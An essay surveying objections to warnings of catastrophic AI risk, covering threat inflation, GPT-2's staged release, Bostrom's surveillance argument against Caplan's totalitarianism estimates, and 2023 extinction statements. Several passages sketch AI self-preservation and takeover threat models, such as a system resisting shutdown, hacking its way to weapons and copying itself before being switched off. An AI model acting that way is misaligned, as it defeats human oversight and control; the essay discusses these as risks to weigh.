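# Objections to catastrophic AI risk warnings: the charge of threat inflation and the fear of government control

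## What is being disputed

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence, and many who study it, warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Critics reply that the warnings exaggerate the danger, and some add that a government strong enough to prevent the catastrophe would be the greater danger. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a sceptical essay from the Washington think tank, traces the worry to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines that design better machines. The worry entered ordinary politics in 2023, when hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

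### The warnings

People with harmful aims might use AI to make a biological weapon, or to break into the computer systems that run hospitals, banks and power grids. Anyone assessing this misuse warning has to estimate uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with other tools, usually the internet alone. Marginal risk, a related term, is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Much in biology depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot take back a release.

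Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. The usual argument is that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it stays switched on and has more resources, so a system far more capable than its makers might resist them even if nobody intended it to.

The least exotic warning is that AI could cause mass job loss by taking over paid work faster than workers can move into other jobs. Unemployment alone is not a catastrophic risk as defined above, but critics say this forecast is exaggerated too.

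### AI systems in December 2026

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes skilled people, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's original tasks that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains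 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Models' judgment lags behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Anthropic offers its strongest model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, is open to everyone, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity must apply for Mythos.

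Even arguments made eighteen months earlier need to be read against that record. In a July 2025 essay, Brookings argued that progress had slowed and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. It inferred from the slow pace that plenty of time remained to solve the control problem. That conclusion now needs other support, because METR reported in November 2026 that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) made the narrower claim that nobody had observed sustained recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI in turn. This claim has held up better, since a doubled pace of progress falls short of that process, though it comes much closer than anything in the record El Louadi examined.

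### What threat inflation means

The charge of exaggeration is called threat inflation, a term from the study of foreign policy. Writing about the Iraq war in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, the political scientists Thrall and Cramer (2009) defined it as an effort by elites to stir up concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They concede that many scholars, including several contributors to their own volume, find the definition imperfect.

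People can be accused of threat inflation whether or not they are sincere. In some of the explanations Thrall and Cramer set out, leaders exaggerate to win votes or budgets. In others, they honestly misjudge the threat, through bias or because they plan for the worst case. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, defines inflation more narrowly as knowing exaggeration, and uses "threat emphasis" for appeals to fear by someone who truly believes a threat is massive. Rosenberg grants that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing a person's intentions. The wider sense is more useful for AI because whether a warning is too large depends on the danger, not on the speaker's state of mind.

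Either way, the definition requires something to compare the warning with. In older cases, a comparison eventually became possible. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a Soviet lead in missiles, which could be counted, and according to the Cato Institute's *High Anxiety*, officials later told him in classified briefings that the United States was ahead. An AI catastrophe has never happened, so there is no past rate to work from, and the dispute is about the probability of a future one. Even waiting will not settle it cleanly. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and none happens, that doesn't show the warning was inflated, because the forecaster considered that outcome more likely and precautions may have helped bring it about.

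Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and acknowledges that no "objective" probability is available. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which implies that a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares those results with the answers of an audience at Harvard University, whose median answer to nearly the same question was about 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, so its figure doesn't represent any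 wider group, but it does show how much the answer depends on who is asked. The wording of a question also affects the answers, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, and no expert has a track record of predicting this particular technology.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of accurate probability forecasts, and they might seem to have no stake in the dispute. In a 2022 tournament, they rated an AI catastrophe much less likely than specialists did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, which gives no reason to prefer either group's long-range forecast.

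The institute's survey of May and June 2026, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, attributes much of the uncertainty to the pace of progress. It asked for the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if by 2030 it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. A disinterested analyst would first have to settle how fast AI will improve, which is a large part of what the two sides dispute.

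Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) reached a similar view in *Why They Disagree*, using language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, each with its supporting premises, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overblown, agrees with Yampolskiy about the present state of the technology, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how quickly capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep up with each new danger. For instance, a personal AI assistant could block manipulative messages much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require software that never has a bug, and an existential failure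 allows no second attempt. One podcast is a narrow sample, and people's public arguments may not reflect their actual motives. Still, if the disagreement is mostly about forecasts, more data about today's models will only partly resolve it.

Critics can more easily prove that a warning is inflated when it is narrow, because a narrow claim can be publicly disproved. Examples include claims that a given model helps novices with a given biological task, or that a certain kind of job will vanish by a certain year.

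### Four claims in one objection

People who call the warnings inflated may mean that catastrophe is less likely than claimed, that the harm would be smaller or slower, that the people giving the warnings stand to gain from them, or that the proposed remedy is worse than the danger. They often treat these as one claim, although none implies the others.

An engineer might warn of a one-in-ten chance that a dam will burst this winter and drown a whole valley, and ask for power to clear the houses by force. Any one of four problems could arise without the others. The true chance might be one in a hundred, which still justifies a brief, orderly evacuation, and the engineer gains nothing from the warning. The odds might be right, but the flood would reach only two streets, which are still worth clearing, and again nobody profits. The engineer might be right about the odds, the flood and the need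 to evacuate, but own the firm that will repair the dam. Or the engineer might be right and have no stake, but the mayor who receives the emergency powers never gives them back.

A little notation shows where each claim bites. Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *D* the damage it would do, *r* the share of the risk that a remedy removes, and *C* the harm the remedy does. The remedy is worth having if

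*p* × *D* × *r* > *C*

Doubts about probability concern *p*, doubts about scale concern *D*, and doubts about the remedy concern *r* and *C*. Speed matters because a slower danger leaves more time to find remedies with a higher *r* and a lower *C*. The speaker's motive is not part of the inequality, but it matters to a listener who has to take *p* and *D* on trust. It matters less when more of the warning rests on tests that other people can repeat.

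One argument for a low *p* is that nobody can yet describe a superintelligence well enough to reason about it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) contains the reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This reply is sound, but it doesn't help anyone choose a value for *p*.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam questions how fast AI is advancing. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with OpenAI's and Google's own data on the work AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Naam still calls the real capabilities impressive. The gap is good evidence against the fastest timelines, but not evidence about how much harm AI could eventually cause.

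Some critics question the motives behind the warnings, because some of the loudest come from people who sell AI. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10–25%, a figure that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites in support of a global halt. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story. A company that frightens legislators might hope for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain, often by burdening their rivals. But AI companies can also profit from reassurance. Meta, which develops AI, gives money to Brookings, which discloses this beneath its essay and says that donations do not influence its authors' findings.

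Proposed remedies differ widely in reach. A modest one is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model. At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a halt that would require coordination among all relevant companies and governments. Critics fear that controls on that scale could lead to stable totalitarianism, a repressive regime that can stay in power indefinitely. If they are right, *C* is as large as *D*. Their warning then has the same difficulty they find in warnings of AI catastrophe, since no regime has ever lasted indefinitely and there is no agreed estimate of the chance that one will.

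The closest available estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will turn authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more such cases pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. This is more direct evidence for the fear of governments using AI than for the fear of AI safety laws.

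### Who objects

Libertarian technology investors tend to focus on the proposed remedy, regulation. They trust competition to produce defences and expect rules to protect the largest firms. Trump administration officials share much of that outlook and also make claims about the motives behind the warnings. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Trump described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" (quoted in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

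Academic sceptics mostly dispute probability and speed, though some also have a political complaint. El Louadi regards the extinction thesis as a distraction from surveillance capitalism (profiting from data about people's behaviour) and from the concentration of computing power in a few hands. Civil-liberties advocates start with surveillance and police and military uses of AI, harms that don't require superintelligence. The columnist Natasha Lennard takes a similar position. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), she objects that the public is being asked to choose between apocalypse and redemption and to ignore data centres and AI war machines, while executives grow rich.

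These camps contradict one another on important points. Ball thinks the industry spreads the fear for its own ends, but Basu notes that Trump has asked why chief executives would seek regulations that could cripple their own companies, which is a fair question for Ball. They disagree even more about the remedy. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, which would hardly reassure anyone who objects to concentrated state power. The journalist Karl Bode also calls the doomsday talk a misdirection, but argues in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026) that the deadlier problem is that America's public-interest regulators no longer function, and wants them working again.

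## Technology panics and the fear of a surveillance state, 2004 to 2022

Both parts of the objection predate today's AI systems. Political scientists developed the charge of threat inflation after the Iraq war, and a technology-policy writer then applied it to the internet. The fear of state control comes from separate academic work on how humanity might destroy itself and what governments would have to do to prevent it.

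### How an inflated threat survived public debate

Democracies are supposed to catch inflated threats, because officials have to defend their claims against rivals, reporters and experts. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann asked why this scrutiny failed in 2002 and 2003, when the Bush administration persuaded most Americans to support a preventive war against Iraq.

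Honest caution can also produce high estimates, so Kaufmann proposed four marks of inflation. Officials make claims that no disinterested expert would find plausible, assert the worst case on many largely unrelated questions, hold reassuring evidence to a stricter standard than alarming evidence, or argue in a circle. The administration argued in a circle when it treated Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of his weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his hostility. Kaufmann found all four marks in the case for war. A reader can look for double standards, circular arguments and a suspicious run of worst cases in an AI warning today, before anyone knows the outcome. Comparing the warning with expert opinion helps less, because experts disagree widely.

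Kaufmann gave five reasons why debate failed to correct the administration's claims about Iraq. First, the administration changed the question from whether the United States could contain Iraqi aggression in the region to whether anything could deter Hussein from attacking Americans directly. Before 2002 most experts had agreed that containment was possible, but few voters had settled views on the new question. Second, the White House controlled the intelligence. Shortly before Congress voted on the use of force, it released part of an official assessment and kept forty caveats and dissents secret. Third, it had more authority on foreign policy than any outside critic. Fourth, the press, the opposition and independent experts did little to counter these advantages. In two weeks of network television coverage before the war, more than half of the 393 people quoted were US officials, and only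 4% were Americans expressing doubt. Fifth, the attacks of 11 September 2001 had frightened the public. In late 2002, between 70% and 90% of Americans told pollsters that Hussein would sooner or later attack the country with weapons of mass destruction. A year after the invasion, with no such weapons found, 57% still believed that Iraq had possessed them.

Kaufmann warned that a single case can't show how common such failures are, and other scholars dispute the explanation. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), for instance, argues that neither executive power nor public fear explains what happened. The comparison with AI is also only partial. AI companies do have privileged information, because they test their models before anyone else can, but they lack a president's authority. A government can also use its information and authority to play down a danger, and in 2026 the president was calling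 AI risks a hoax.

### From Iraq to the internet

Adam Thierer's *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013) applied Thrall and Cramer's definition of threat inflation to information technology. Thierer, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, used "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially when young people use it.

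He had plenty of examples. In 1995 a researcher named Martin Rimm reported that 83.5% of online images were pornographic. *Time* ran a cover story, lawmakers quoted the figure, and Congress soon passed a law against indecent material online, although other researchers had discredited the study within weeks. In 2006, 410 members of the House voted to keep social networks out of schools and libraries for fear of predators, but the bill died in the Senate. A Justice Department study had found that only 115 of an estimated 150,200 child abductions were kidnappings by strangers of the kind parents most fear. In 2011 a state intelligence centre in Illinois reported that a cyberattack had hit a water utility where a pump had failed, and press reports blamed Russian hackers. Federal investigators found that a contractor had logged in while travelling in Russia, and that the pump had failed for an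 unrelated mechanical reason.

Thierer worried most that repeated false alarms would lead the public to ignore true ones, draw attention away from larger dangers and push lawmakers towards the precautionary principle. Under that principle, nobody may use an invention until its developer proves it harmless. Thierer argued that a strict version would forbid nearly everything, since nobody can prove the absence of harm. He set out four possible responses to a risky technology: prohibition, regulation in advance, resilience (teaching and equipping people to cope) and simple adaptation. For information technology he usually preferred the last two, because people learn safety by trial and error.

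Thierer's examples support him on those particular alarms, but he chose alarms that had failed, and a fair count would include the warnings that came true. Trial and error also requires people to survive their errors, as Thierer accepted. He wrote that societies let people learn to use hammers for themselves, but that prohibition may be the right answer for uranium. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, later called 2023 and early 2024 banner years for panics about AI. Whether "panic" is the right word depends on whether advanced AI is more like a hammer or uranium, and old scares about websites are poor evidence on that question.

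### GPT-2: false alarm or rehearsal

The first well-known dispute of this kind over a language model came in 2019. On 14 February, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, though it often needed a few tries and sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), whose authors included Dario Amodei, OpenAI said it would withhold the trained model, the dataset and the training code, and release only a much smaller version. It feared fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, which are real harms but far less serious than a catastrophe. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Much of the coverage was less cautious, and The Gradient's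 *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* describes a flurry of stories about research becoming "too dangerous to release".

By May OpenAI had replaced its refusal with a staged release. It published increasingly large versions, leaving time after each to study the effects, and shared the biggest ones early with selected research partners. A version with 345 million parameters came out in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model followed on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported.

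When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size, so the final increase in size added little credibility. Other partners found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to generate propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

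MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers had dismissed OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had built an open copy of GPT-2, told the magazine that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected to hints of danger without evidence. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) put the cost of training a comparable model from scratch at around $20.

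The other lesson was that OpenAI had practiced restricting a release while little was at stake. Jack Clark, its policy director, argued in 2019 that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them if none existed. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought the staged release did little because the model was so easy to copy, but she saw value in the precedent. Anthropic later used the same idea when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

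It is unclear from the record which lesson is right. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of visible misuse is weak evidence of what would have happened if the full model had been released in February. There is also no proof that the delay prevented anything, since others were already reproducing the model. It is clearer that the mistake, if it was one, did little harm. Researchers waited nine months and no new law or agency remained after the scare, whereas the inflated threat in Iraq had led to a war.

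Clark later moved closer to the critics on one point. In a 2024 retrospective, excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*, he called policy "a ratchet" and wrote that proposals built around risk tend to hand great power to a regulator, and that governments seldom give such power back.

### Bostrom's case for control

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the strongest argument for building that kind of power. It was published in the same month that the full GPT-2 was released. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

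Bostrom argues that nuclear weapons turned out grey because the material for a bomb is very hard to make. If common household materials had been enough, almost anyone could have destroyed a city. Nearly everyone would refuse, but in a population of billions some people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would do it out of hatred, delusion or curiosity.

He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He describes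 four ways this could happen.

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Policing that stops almost every attempt |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | A global authority able to bind states |
| Worse global warming | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Rules that every state enforces |
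| Surprising strangelets (a physics experiment that destroys the planet) | A technology carries a danger its users overlook | More caution before first use, if others are cautious too |

AI has a small part in this scheme. Bostrom names it once, alongside biological weapons and drone swarms, as something that could create a first-strike problem, and otherwise treats it mainly as a surveillance tool.

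He considers two remedies that would leave political institutions largely alone, and finds both inadequate. He thinks stopping all technological development is unrealistic and that permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. He doesn't think changing people's motives would achieve much either. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%, because very few people would be needed to cause it with a powerful enough weapon.

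That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom illustrates extreme policing by imagining everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the feed and alert human officers, who could question the wearer or send police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global output. The world would also need global governance, because a man-made pandemic could begin in a single state that refused to monitor its citizens. He thinks waiting for clear proof of danger is risky, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours ahead. Governments might therefore have to build it early and keep it on standby.

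Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether the surveillance would be worth its drawbacks, and acknowledges that he says almost nothing about them. He does mention that better social control could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. One commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, complains that people often misread him as simply advocating mass surveillance. The complaint is fair, since his whole argument is conditional. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted the condition, that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way.

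### Caplan's case against it

Eleven years earlier, the economist Bryan Caplan had examined the opposite danger in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century had not lasted. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese systems softened after less committed men succeeded Stalin and Mao. These regimes also weakened because their leaders and subjects could see that another system worked better in richer and freer countries.

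Each of these weaknesses could disappear. Better surveillance would make dissent harder, and longer lifespans would put off the succession problem. Genetic or psychological screening might let a regime pick loyal successors. Most importantly, people living under a world government would have no freer country to compare it with.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5%. His figure fell to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decline, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. He presented these as guesses, and nobody can check them against past cases. Still, they show that he thought almost all of the danger depended on the world losing its independent states, and the global governance Bostrom argued for would be a step in that direction.

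He conceded that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he thought the history of such regimes was full of problems that people had wrongly considered intolerable. This connects the charge of threat inflation to the fear of government control, because exaggerating a threat can make a permanent loss of freedom seem reasonable.

### Weighing the two dangers

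Bostrom says that the reason for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as his hypothesis is probable. Caplan's estimates concern the other side of the scale. Let Δ*p* be the fall in the probability of catastrophe that a control would bring about, and *D* the loss if the catastrophe happened. Let Δ*q* be the rise in the probability of stable totalitarianism, and *T* the loss from that. The control is worth having only if

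Δ*p* × *D* > Δ*q* × *T*

This is the earlier inequality, *p* × *D* × *r* > *C*, with Δ*p* replacing *p* × *r* and the harm *C* limited to one political danger. Passing the test isn't enough to justify a control, because a control also has ordinary drawbacks such as lost research.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. Both sets put the loss from catastrophe at 100 units and the loss from stable totalitarianism at 80.

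| | Illustrative set A | Illustrative set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe without the control | 4% | 10% |
| Chance of catastrophe with it | 2% | 9% |
| Rise in the chance of stable totalitarianism | 0.5 points | 3 points |
| Expected gain (Δ*p* × *D*) | 0.02 × 100 = 2.0 | 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 |
| Expected harm (Δ*q* × *T*) | 0.005 × 80 = 0.4 | 0.03 × 80 = 2.4 |
| Does the control pass? | Yes | No |

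Catastrophe is more than twice as likely in set B, but the control fails there because it removes only a tenth of the danger and creates a larger political danger.

Caplan put the risk of a lasting dictatorship at 5% overall and 25% under a single world state, a difference of 20 percentage points. If dictatorship and catastrophe are equally great losses, world government, the most sweeping remedy, would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 20 points over the same period. Anyone who puts the total risk of catastrophe below 20% could not justify world government on those numbers, even if it removed the risk completely. This is a rough use of his estimates, because a world that ends up with one government might differ from ours in other ways too. Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to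 a few closely monitored providers. These would hardly change the odds of a lasting dictatorship, so a small gain in safety could justify them.

Timing affects both sides of the inequality. If Clark is right about the ratchet, even a temporary emergency power raises Δ*q*, because a government may keep it after the danger has passed. Evidence since 2023 on how AI assists repression is relevant to the size of that increase. Controls that governments adopt only once the danger is obvious may have a Δ*p* close to zero if Bostrom is right about short warnings.

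## Extinction warnings and the replies to them, 2023 to 2025

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the debate about catastrophic AI risk, previously held mostly among academics, reached a mass audience. By the end of May 2023, researchers and company heads had signed two public warnings. Critics replied within weeks, and sceptics still rely mostly on the arguments made in those replies.

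### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs refused, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to agree on protocols that made new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter eventually had 31,810 signatories, and the institute's newsletter listed the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak among them. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to loss of control of civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction".

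Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that no leading lab paused. They examine three popular objections premise by premise and find all three unconvincing. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral party, but readers can check its reasoning.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed. They included Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from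 Meta's leadership had signed.

The statement made a claim about the probability and size of a catastrophe but proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about regulation could sign it together. The lack of a proposed remedy also let critics imagine whichever one they most feared.

### Can software want anything?

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen replied a week later in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and has no goals because it is not alive. He also called the warnings unscientific because nobody had named a test that could prove them wrong, and accused some supporters of regulation of wanting protection from competitors.

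The usual argument for loss of control does not require a living machine, though. A chess program has no desires, but it still takes its opponent's queen. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, had already written in April 2023 that if superintelligence caused extinction, it would probably be because it was competent and had goals that conflicted with ours, not because it "turned evil or conscious". The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating a copy of Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen also promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor. If software can behave compassionately without having feelings, it does not need malice to behave destructively.

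Progress since 2023 has weakened Andreessen's premise that software has no goals. Companies now sell AI agents that pursue an assigned goal through hours of work, so software does have goals in the sense that matters for safety. The warning's further claim, that an agent will form its own goals and defend them against people, doesn't follow from this and still needs evidence.

Andreessen's complaint that the warning can't be tested is stronger. Nobody can run a trial of extinction, and a theory that fits every result is no use to a government. But the warning has intermediate steps, and researchers have since tested some of them, including whether models resist being switched off. If such tests kept finding no problem as models grew more capable, the warning should carry less weight. Andreessen's own opening claim, that AI will not destroy the world, has the same weakness, and he offered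 no test for it.

In their 2024 paper on "technopanic", Weiss-Blatt and colleagues examined the language of the warnings. They listed four telltale signs: quasi-religious talk of end times, repeated allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping intervention, and silence about trade-offs. Their examples include a *Time* essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They accept that AI can pose real threats, but worry that extreme language leads legislators to adopt rules that stifle useful inventions.

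Failing to mention trade-offs is a fault in an argument, but the other signs are poor guides to whether a warning is inflated. A panicking writer would probably call for sweeping intervention, but so would a calm one who had correctly identified an enormous danger. Kaufmann's marks of inflation, such as circular reasoning and double standards of evidence, are more useful because they concern the reasoning. The paper also cites Tegmark's passage about competent machines as an example of extreme rhetoric, though the passage contains an argument that deserves an answer.

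### People as the nearer danger

On the day the extinction statement appeared, a philosopher, an AI developer and a computer scientist objected to it in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, sooner and more easily. They thought the greatest risks of past technologies had come from people who used them to gather power and wealth. In their view, the company heads who signed the statement were well placed to do the same, and rules aimed at future rogue systems might strengthen those executives' position.

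They also told the signatories that if existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the companies should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger depended on a scientific advance that nobody could yet anticipate, they argued, harms already under way should take priority.

A person can escape the dilemma by believing that the danger is some years away and that preparing for it will take just as long. The rogue-human argument is also less reassuring than it seems, because it moves the catastrophic risk from the machine to its user, who might cause mass death with AI's help. Swoboda and colleagues add that fixing human failings would prevent some AI disasters but perhaps not all, and that governments can work on both problems.

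The premise about urgency has held up worst. Lazar and colleagues wrote that most signatories believed runaway AI was "a way off yet", which was a fair reading in 2023. It needs new support now that AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Nothing since 2023 has weakened their claim about people and power, and more capable AI makes it more pressing.

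Concerns about present harms and extinction can overlap, although many people treat them as rival causes. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that the political and social harms of existing AI could worsen other existential risks, and the pause letter cited their paper.

### Checkpoints on the way to extinction

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, researchers at Google and universities in Montreal, made a more detailed argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They granted for argument's sake that superintelligence was possible and asked how it could kill everyone. Species have wiped out others by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing their environment, and the researchers argued that AI was in no position to do any of these.

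AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and cables. A superintelligence would know this, the argument goes, and would try to preserve humanity. It could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data-centre construction were all fully automated, and people could stop at each step towards such an economy. Governments could also refuse to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction. If an AI tried to manipulate people into helping it, they could defend themselves much as they do against phishing, with training and better software.

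Swoboda and colleagues separate the checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it. They think the later ones would fail because a superintelligence could hack its way to weapons instead of waiting for permission, make money on financial markets, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. The earlier checkpoint, not building it at all, requires people to recognise a dangerous system in advance and every developer to hold back. The labs' response to the pause letter gives little reason to expect such restraint.

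The answer about the later checkpoints relies heavily on defining the system as one that outperforms people at almost everything, then infers that it would get round almost any obstacle. But skill at hacking does not produce a robot workforce that can run a chip factory. The strongest argument in the *Noema* article is that AI systems depend on people for physical work, and progress in software has not refuted it. However, this dependence protects people less than the article suggests, because a system that needs people to keep the power on has a reason to keep some of them alive but no particular reason to obey them.

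Their confidence that people would see the danger coming has held up less well. Richards and colleagues called the checkpoints "red flags", but METR found in November 2026 that AI capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which suggests that developers could pass some of the checkpoints without noticing.

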